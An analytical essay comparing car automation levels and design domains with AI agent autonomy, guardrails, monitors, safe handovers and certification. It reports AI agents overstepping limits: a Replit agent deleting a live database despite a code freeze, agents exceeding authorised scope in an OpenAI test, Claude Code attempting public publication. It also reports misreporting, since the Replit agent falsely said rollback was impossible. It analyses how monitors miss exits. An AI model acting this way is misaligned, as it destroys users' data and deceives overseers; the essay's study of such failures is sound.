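A car maker can only design a car to cope with rain, slow down or stop, because it cannot keep the rain away. The shop can remove some conditions. An agent without a tool for changing bank details cannot change them through its tools, and an agent whose account has no access to the payroll system cannot read a salary there. The payment service can reject any refund above $100, even if the model requests one after a customer claims that the limit no longer applies.

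These limits are also exact. The shop's software can always tell $100.00 from $100.01, while a vehicle has to estimate how hard it is raining. A block works best outside the model, in code or accounts that the agent cannot change, because the block then applies however the model interprets a message.

Blocking an agent's tools does less to control what it writes. In 2024 Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, a case that Hong and colleagues cite as a warning to companies. The shop's agent could also mislead a customer by email. The barriers also need testing, because containment of frontier models has sometimes failed, as OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

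### How many stated rules software can enforce

Hong and colleagues first looked for rules precise enough to enforce. They reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of agents that use tools. In 49 of them, the designers gave the agent no safety rules, and in another 19 they gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining the term.

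Only seven benchmarks had rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, and two of those had rules only for individual tasks. The other five had general rules, and all five tested agents with a limited job and a fixed set of tools. This supports the basic idea of an ODD, that people find it easier to list rules once they have narrowed the work. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for such agents still had no general rules that could be checked this way.

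The team then examined the policies for three agents: one in customer service, one that acts as a voice assistant in a car, and one that works with medical records. The medical benchmark had no suitable policy, so the researchers used language models to generate one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. For each rule, they asked whether ordinary program code could enforce it with one of six "symbolic guardrails". These are fixed checks that don't rely on a model's judgement. The shop could adapt them as follows:

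| Guardrail | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|
| API validation (checking a tool request before executing it) | Confirm that a refund is at most $100 and goes to the original card |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool request nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic (rules about order) | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other customers' details from reaching the agent |
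| User confirmation | Have the program itself ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | Send a fixed message after each refund |

The guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%): 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for medical records. Of these 93, 88 needed only simple methods, most often API validation. For example, an airline agent in the original customer-service benchmark could cancel a flight that had already taken place, because the rule against it appeared only in the model's instructions. A check in the cancellation tool would have prevented this.

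The rules that code could not enforce were about tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in countless ways. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing it with a weaker but more precise rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want my hotel paid for" would get no compensation. The company has to decide whether certain enforcement is worth the lost flexibility.

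The 74% figure shouldn't be applied to agents in general. Two of the three policies came from the few benchmarks with checkable rules, and the researchers asked for checkable rules when they generated most of the third. They call 74% a conservative lower bound because other checks might enforce more of the rules. That is reasonable for these three policies, but an organisation with vaguer policies would probably get a much lower figure. The percentage also gives every rule equal weight, although a ban on inventing information may matter more than several rules about formatting a request.

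Most of the 93 enforceable rules are part of the permission boundary. They stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket or acting before a customer logs in. They wouldn't detect a permitted request that is unlike anything in the tests, such as the complaint about the scalded child.

In the last part of the study, the researchers ran the agents without the guardrails but with the full policy in their instructions, and counted the tasks that included a violation a guardrail would have blocked. They then reran the ordinary tasks with the guardrails on.

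| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (50 tasks) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline customer service (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant (100 tasks) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300 tasks) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
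| Medical records, hostile user (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the guardrails on, the violation rate was necessarily zero, because the software rejected every request that broke one of these rules. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejected request helps because the error message explains the problem and the agent can try something else. The improvements were statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical records, but not for the airline.

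Both models are well behind current ones, which would probably break fewer rules. The hostile test is still a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Language models wrote its tasks, each targeting a particular rule, and GPT-5 broke at least one rule in 62% of them. Because the tasks were designed to cause violations, that figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary user would see one.

The medical test also produced evidence for narrowing an agent's tools. In one version, the agent could send general web requests to the records system, and violations occurred in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of hostile ones. When the researchers replaced the general tools with eight specific ones but had not yet added guardrails, the rates fell to 23% and 62%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 59% instead of 64%, but the guardrails then raised completion to 67%.

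### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The company Nolla Health is testing a narrowly bounded AI system on real patients. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's app issue first-time acne prescriptions under staged physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The app rates the acne's severity, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

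The app can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients must be adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, and the agreement excludes oral drugs, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

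Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Software can reject any drug that isn't on the list. But the app itself judges from photographs whether the acne is mild enough, so if it gets this wrong, it could treat a patient outside its domain without detecting a problem. The pregnancy exclusion depends on what the patient reports.

The drug list reduces the harm from such errors. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the medicines carry little risk, and HealthDay reports that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A permitted drug may still be unsuitable for a particular patient, so the agreement also needs exclusions and physicians. The head of the American Medical Association doubts that AI tools practising medicine on their own can meet the standards required of doctors.

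Physicians review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions itself and physicians review them weekly. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The drugs and the eligible patients stay the same throughout, so in J3016's terms, Nolla keeps one domain and changes the human role.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two conditions Nolla must meet to reach each new stage. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a case it should pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

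The second condition covers only 100 patients, too few to show that such errors are rare. If the AI missed a hard stop in 1% of patients, and the errors were independent, the chance of no misses among the first 100 patients would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among the next 400 it would be under 2%, so the second stage is a much better test. But in that stage, prescriptions reach the pharmacy before a physician sees them.

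Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). These tests support the domain more strongly if they included enough patients near its limits, such as people with acne between moderate and severe.

Utah also enforces the boundary through law. The state has agreed not to apply certain licensing rules to Nolla, but only for the service in the agreement. According to Holland & Knight, the state can still take enforcement action over anything outside that service, and the agreement does not protect against liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that acceptance into the programme is not an endorsement of a product.

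An earlier Utah pilot shows how a permission boundary can help when a domain is hard to defend. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely. For controlled drugs, which a manipulative user might want most, it cited hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing them without authorisation. At that stage, a licensed practitioner also had to authorise every request.

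## Can agents recognise their limits and hand over safely?

The hard stops in Doctronic's system work only for limits somebody wrote down beforehand. For other limits, something has to detect when an agent has left the conditions its owner tested it in. At Levels 3 and 4, J3016 assigns this task to the driving system, which must then summon a person or stop safely.

### Missed exits on the road

After years of operation, driverless taxis still sometimes fail at the first step, recognising their limits. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides that day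 in every market where it offered them, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite the corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May.

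In J3016's terms, the cars could have failed in two ways. If Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) excludes closed lanes, they failed to recognise that they had left it. If it includes them, the cars were still inside the ODD but failed to detect and respond to an event. The distinction matters to the engineers fixing the software, but not to the road workers. In both cases, the cars had to recognise the closure before they could react to it.

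Exits are hard to detect in general because a system that misreads its surroundings may also misread the evidence that it has left its domain. The shop's agent has the same weakness, since it relies on one model both to notice an injury and to call for help. If the model reads a complaint about a scalded child as an ordinary complaint about a cracked kettle, it may not call for help.

### Do agents know when to stop?

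One measurable part of the problem is whether a language model declines to answer when it doesn't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines the other 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

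Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but this did not make it better at recognising what it didn't know. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right.

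Developers can reduce guessing. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. But a model could reach 0% by declining every question, which would make it useless to the shop. A factual test also covers only part of what an agent needs to notice. The shop's agent might know every relevant fact about kettles, burns and refunds and still not treat the injury as a reason to stop.

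Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent responds to its own uncertainty to some extent. However, the analysis counts the questions the agent asked, not the times it should have asked but didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

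An agent must also respect the limits it recognises. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task, which may tempt it to exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases when run without OpenAI's production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This improvement addresses a dangerous kind of exit, in which an agent cannot finish the job within its limits and looks for a way around them. In the scalding complaint, by contrast, the agent can easily finish the refund and meets no obstacle that might prompt it to stop.

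Hsu and colleagues propose testing boundary detection separately for each deployment. An agent should recognise when a request, resource or state is outside its assessed domain, then halt, refuse or escalate as its Profile specifies. In their example, a market-research agent refuses to act on a margin call (a demand that an investor deposit more money). That boundary is fairly clear because market research and handling margin calls are such different jobs. A test made up of such cases would make the agent look better at detecting boundaries than it is, and the shop would learn more from complaints that differ from ordinary ones by a single sentence.

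### When exits are rare

The shop could add a separate monitor that checks each of the agent's actions. If the agent rarely leaves its domain, even a monitor with low error rates will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are outside its domain. A monitor with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 95 of those 100 actions, along with 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones.

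| | Real exits | Ordinary actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| The monitor stays silent | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, which is under 9%. In general, if b is the share of actions that are exits, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

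When b is 0.1%, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even with 100% sensitivity, only about 9.1% of alerts would be real. To make half of the alerts real, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a monitor Anthropic built to block dangerous commands flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With those error rates, the shop's monitor would raise 83 real alerts and about 400 false ones. About 17% of its alerts would be real, twice the share in the first example, but it would miss 17 exits instead of 5.

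How much these false alarms matter depends on how quickly they arrive. If the shop's agent handles 300 conversations a day and takes three actions in each, it needs about 111 days to reach 100,000 actions. At the original error rates, staff would see around ten alerts a day, and on most days no more than one would be real. Staff have time to read ten alerts, so the greater danger is that they will stop expecting to find a real problem after a week of false ones.

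The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are spread evenly. Suppose all 100 exits come from one faulty batch of kettles, and customers describe the injuries in similar words. A monitor that misses the first complaint may then miss nearly all of them. Waymo's three cars entered the same closure, so the second and third cars, running the same software, gave little protection against the first one's mistake.

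### Taking over a car

At Level 3, a driver may be reading when the alert to take over comes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people respond. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages from individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

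At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds, and by then the driver has only begun to respond. In a simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, allows for drivers who are slow to respond. The car must issue a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, and keep driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It then slows down in a controlled way with its hazard lights on until it stops. If the car can predict an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before reaching it. The system must also check throughout that the driver is in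 the seat, belted and available to take over.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) object to the definition of Level 3 in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. Under J3016, the fallback-ready user is expected to respond appropriately to a request to intervene. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that nobody can guarantee this, since a person who notices the alert may still act too late or do the wrong thing. A designer therefore has to decide what the car does when the person fails.

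J3016 levels assign roles but do not predict how well people will perform them, which leaves the safety problem of poor performance for others to solve. UN Regulation 157 addresses it by requiring the car to stop even if the driver does nothing, which J3016 does not require at Level 3. Stopping is a last resort because a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

SAE International also considers the opposite danger, that a person takes over when the system would have coped better. Designers of a Level 4 feature may prevent its user from performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash. An agent might need the same protection partway through a series of payments, when an employee who takes over could pay somebody twice.

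### Approving an agent's actions

Nobody has measured takeover times for agents as thoroughly as for drivers, but Anthropic has published data on how people supervise Claude Code. The agent used to ask for permission before running most commands, so its users were closer to Level 2 drivers than to Level 3 users.

Users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests. To test this, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen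 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. But even if engineers working on their own code caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing a mode in which an automated classifier makes these decisions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

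The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Plans may contain more to disagree with than commands do, but the contrast still supports giving people a few substantial decisions instead of many small ones. The shop's staff might check refunds more carefully by reviewing a daily plan for handling a faulty batch than by clicking through 60 requests.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.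 The interruption rate also does not measure how many harmful actions finished before anyone interrupted.

In Hsu and colleagues' tier T3, an agent does the whole task and calls a person when it is uncertain. They think the risk in this tier lies in the handoff. They argue that a T4 agent, which acts without approval at the time but has a tested safe state, may be safer than a T3 agent whose reviewers have stopped paying attention. To check the reviewers, they suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal, intercepting it before it takes effect, and counting how often someone catches it. For example, a shop could insert a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

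### Reconstructing what the agent did

A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, such as where the other cars are, and usually doesn't need to know how they got there. An employee who takes over from an agent has no equivalent view, because the state of the work depends on what the agent has read, changed and promised.

Suppose the shop's agent has exchanged nine messages with a customer who ordered two kettles. It refunded one and offered to replace the other, and the customer then asked for a second refund. The employee is asked only whether to approve another $45. To decide, the employee needs to know which kettle the first refund covered, whether the payment went through, whether the replacement has left the warehouse and what the agent promised by email. If the agent confused the two kettles in its second step, every later step may look reasonable, so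 reading only the last few might not reveal the mistake.

Longer tasks make this worse. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes, according to Anthropic. A person called in at the end of such a turn could have hundreds of actions to catch up on. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In about 14% of interruptions, they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. Most of the other interruptions were closer to J3016's remote assistance than to a takeover.

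The agent can write a summary to save time, but an agent that confused two kettles will probably repeat the mistake in its summary. A safer handover would take the facts from the shop's systems, such as the payment record and the sent emails, and use the agent's text only to explain why it stopped. The handover should also list any unfinished actions and the deadline for a decision.

### When waiting is free

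Agents do have one great advantage over cars, because an agent can often wait for hours without harm, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening. If an agent writing a research report stops on Friday evening to ask about a source, the report will be no worse for waiting until Monday. Whoever takes over can read the whole history first, and response time hardly matters.

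An agent can safely stop and wait for a person only when it has left nothing half-finished and nothing else needs an immediate response. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a model approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, so no person could take part in the decision. In other cases, the harm from waiting grows gradually. A customer can wait a day for a refund on a kettle, but needs an answer at once if the kettle is smoking. A database change that stops midway may prevent everyone else from placing orders.

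The owner must also decide what the agent does if nobody answers. Under UN Regulation 157, a car stops if the driver doesn't respond, while a system at Level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale goes ahead with its action. Stopping is clearly better when an agent is about to delete records. Going ahead may be better when it is about to block a stolen card, since a mistaken block is easier to undo than a theft.

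According to Anthropic, Claude Code hands over to its user by going back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and in a mode with no user to ask, it ends the process instead. Ending the process prevents further actions but does not undo those already taken.

### A minimal risk condition for software

A car's minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state, but an agent can stop and still leave the systems it was working on unstable. If someone cuts its power while it is moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. Feng and colleagues' off switch for L5 agents would have the same effect if the user pressed it at the wrong moment.

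SAE International's J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities and notes that having one doesn't necessarily bring the other. An agent that is good at its job may likewise be bad at dealing with failure. Anthropic reports an internal case in which Claude Code tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. This fallback was far riskier than leaving the report where it was. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

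Software engineers have three main ways to make a failure safe: pause the work, roll it back to an earlier state, or take a compensating action that offsets it. Goujon's AAM/5C accepts rollback or a tested compensating action. How well any of the three works depends on what the agent was doing.

| | Half-finished database migration | Sent email | Paid refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Prevents more changes, but may leave records in two formats | Prevents only further emails | Prevents a second payment |
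| Roll back | Possible if the database can cancel the whole change, or from a backup | Impossible once the email has arrived | Possible only if the payment service has not yet processed it |
| Compensate | Run a tested script that converts the changed records back | Send a correction | Ask the customer to return the money |

A database migration changes how a database stores its records. The shop might split each customer's address into separate fields for street and postcode. If the whole change runs as one transaction, a failure at any step leaves the old version intact. But large migrations often run in batches, and pausing halfway leaves some addresses in the old format and some in the new. The warehouse software may then print blank labels. Restoring last night's backup would repair the addresses but erase today's orders unless the shop had saved them elsewhere. Finishing the migration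 is sometimes safer than reversing it, just as it may be safer for a car on a bridge to reach the far side before stopping.

SAE International allows an automated system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. The car may also limit its own speed and steering, which engineers call limp-home mode. An agent in trouble could have a comparable mode that lets it read records and finish or reverse its current operation, but not begin anything new.

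An email offers fewer options. A correction helps only if the customer reads it before relying on the first message, and the shop may still have to honour what the agent promised. A refund is easier to contain if the shop attaches a unique identifier to each one, so that the payment service recognises a repeated request and pays only once. The agent can then safely retry after a lost connection. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, though, the shop has to ask for the money back, and the customer may refuse.

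Hsu and colleagues rank twelve classes of action partly by reversibility. They rate drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, internal notes as reversible, messages to outsiders as hard to reverse, and a completed transfer of funds as irreversible. They describe changes to permissions or live infrastructure as both irreversible and "risk-amplifying", because such changes can give an agent the means to do further harm.

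Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents currently do. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models, and about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions, so the share may be higher in a business that mostly sends messages or moves money.

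An agent can't stop safely once it has taken one of these actions, so it has to hand over beforehand, while waiting still does little harm. The shop can let its agent draft any number of emails and have it stop only before sending one that admits liability for an injury.

### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He reported that he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that deleted the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

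Each of the three steps failed. The order to freeze the code was explicit, so the agent did not need to detect a subtle change, but nothing outside the model enforced the order. The agent did not ask before deleting the records, although waiting would have done no harm. Afterwards it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

The last failure is the most instructive for designing a safe stop. A means of recovery existed, but the agent misreported it, and a user who believed the message might have abandoned the data or started rebuilding it by hand. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car whose main electrical power fails uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. Recovery from an agent's mistake should similarly be independent of the agent. The database service should report which backups exist, and a person should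 be able to restore one without the agent's help.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. An agent confined to a development copy cannot delete the live records, even if it doesn't know which database it is using.

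## Can outsiders verify a level or a domain?

Before buying an agent, a company that had read about Lemkin's lost database would want evidence that the agent stays within its limits, preferably from someone other than the seller. J3016 offers little help, because a driving level records what the manufacturer intends, and SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests can verify the level. The manufacturer typically bases it on knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing that most outsiders don't have.

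Evidence about the design can still contradict a claimed level. For example, if an inspector found that an operations centre's staff rota included people assigned to perform the fallback remotely, the inspector could dispute a claim of Level 4 without testing the car.

A rule such as "no agents above Level 3" would therefore mostly regulate how developers describe their agents. A regulator would do better to ask for separate claims, each needing a different kind of evidence. Suppose the online shop states that its agent cannot refund more than $100 without approval, that staff read every email before it goes out, and that the agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. An auditor could check the refund limit by reading the program that enforces it, and could check the claim about emails by comparing approval logs with sent messages. Measuring the error rate would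 take a very large number of tests, and no autonomy level specifies an error rate.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. Developers would store the certificate with the agent's other data, so that people building a system from several agents could see how independently each one can work.

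To obtain a certificate, a developer gives the issuer a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on a safety case, a documented argument from evidence that a system is safe in a stated setting. The issuer runs its own private tests, then either grants the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case.

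Feng and colleagues set no expiry date for the certificate, whereas Hsu and colleagues' Profiles expire after a set period. If a supplier changed its model without notice, the shop might keep relying on a certificate that no longer applied.

It is hard to prove by testing that an agent operates no higher than a given level. An issuer could watch an L4 agent ask for approval before 500 payments and still not know whether it would ask before the next one. If a separate program blocks every payment until somebody approves it, the issuer can inspect that program instead.

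Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, T, it is at L5. If it falls short, a user helps by approving or rejecting its actions, as at L4. The user becomes more involved in later rounds until the agent reaches T. The issuer works out the level from a log of the user's help. Classifying an agent as L1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

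The result depends on the tasks and on T. Suppose T is 90% and the shop's agent succeeds alone on 96% of simple refunds but only 80% of disputed ones. It would be at L5 on simple refunds and at a lower level on disputed ones, with no change to its design. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is separate from capability. The test would help the shop decide how many staff to assign, but how much help an agent needs doesn't establish an upper limit on what it will do without asking.

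### Levels from public information

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* assigned Feng and colleagues' levels to 30 products without relying on the developers' cooperation. Seven researchers, including Feng, filled in 45 fields for each product, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers available by the end of 2025. Where they could, they opened accounts to explore the interfaces, but they ran no experiments. For platforms where customers build their own agents, they rated the most capable agent a customer could easily set up.

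Several products received a range of levels:

| Product | Level | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, a chat assistant that can use websites | L2 to L4 | It needs approval for sensitive steps such as paying |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | L1 to L4 | It resembles a chatbot in planning mode, but can take many steps alone when the user turns on automatic approval |
| Perplexity Comet, a web browser with an agent | L4 to L5 | It proceeds alone once the user has made a request |
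| HubSpot Breeze, a tool for building business agents | L1 to L3 during design, L5 in use | A customer sets up the agent, which new data or events can then trigger without approval |

The ranges are fair because customers can adjust these products. But a rating of L1 to L4 excludes only one of the five levels, so a regulator could do little with it. The HubSpot rating also shows a gap between the scale and the products, because Feng and colleagues require an L5 agent to have an emergency off switch, but the researchers found no documented way to stop a HubSpot agent.

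Public information was scarcest on safety, evaluation and social impact, where a safety regulator would most need it. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries in this category. Only four products had safety documents about the agent itself, not just the underlying model, and only three had documented third-party testing. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but under a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

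A second researcher reviewed every entry in the Index, and the two researchers had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 (under 3%). But most fields record facts such as a product's price or legal owner, on which people rarely disagree. The Index gives no separate figure for how often two people would assign the same product the same autonomy level. Feng and colleagues don't give one either, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question for future work. Until somebody measures this, a buyer can't know whether a one-level difference between two products reflects the products or the people who rated them.

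### Scoring the code

One study reports agreement between raters, though for a different scale. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers read each application's code without running it and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. They based the ratings partly on particular settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never.

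The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall value was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but agreement varied by attribute.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Kappa |
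|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interactions have no set limit | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |
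| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |

Despite the low kappa of 0.30 for actions, the raters probably agreed on most applications. Eight applications ended up with the top rating and two with the middle one. If the individual ratings were equally lopsided, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they agreed about 78% of the time. But they probably had trouble identifying the exceptions, which are the cases a regulator would want to find. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools outside the framework, which complicates the review.

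Even the agreed scores can be hard to interpret. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one subagent that requires a person and others that don't. The researchers gave Dream Team the highest autonomy rating for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. The person may matter more in GraphRAG, but someone who saw only the scores would think the two applications had little in common.

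The method is cheap, and an inspector can apply it before an agent can do any damage. It suits the parts of a claim that can be determined from code, such as whether an agent can reach the internet. It doesn't cover what happens after a failure, so it couldn't distinguish J3016's Level 3 from Level 4. Feng and colleagues object that it also misses how an agent and its user interact in practice. An inspector also needs the code, but 23 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* are fully closed.

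### Certifying an operating envelope

A certificate for a domain has to cover more than settings. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an Agent Operational Envelope with five parts:

E = (Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ)

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at an American financial company.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
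| Π | Permitted actions | Flag a transaction, file reports or escalate, but not approve a loan or make a trade |
| Σ | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity and sanctions |
| Φ | Safety properties that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report |
| Γ | Regulations that limit its decisions | Federal rules on reporting transactions |
| Λ | Autonomy level, from L0 to L3 | L2: acts within its limits and escalates when uncertain |

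A run complies with the envelope only if every step satisfies the first four parts. The fifth part determines how demanding the tests should be. A more autonomous agent has to be tested in more scenarios and pass a larger share of them.

Tuan and Sanyal would generate the tests from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, rules and measures. For each regulation, they would generate at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. For a rule with a threshold, they would also generate cases just above and below it. The American duty to report large cash transactions, for example, would be tested with amounts just above and below $10,000.

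An agent's Trust Certificate depends on its results. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is Approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's review before deployment, and one below 80% is Rejected. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, model and ontology, and the certificate expires after a set time.

The evidence so far is more about the tests than the agents. Tuan and Sanyal had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They varied the information the model received, then checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered and how many of 25 inserted faults they detected.

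| Information for writing the tests | Requirements covered | Faults caught when run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
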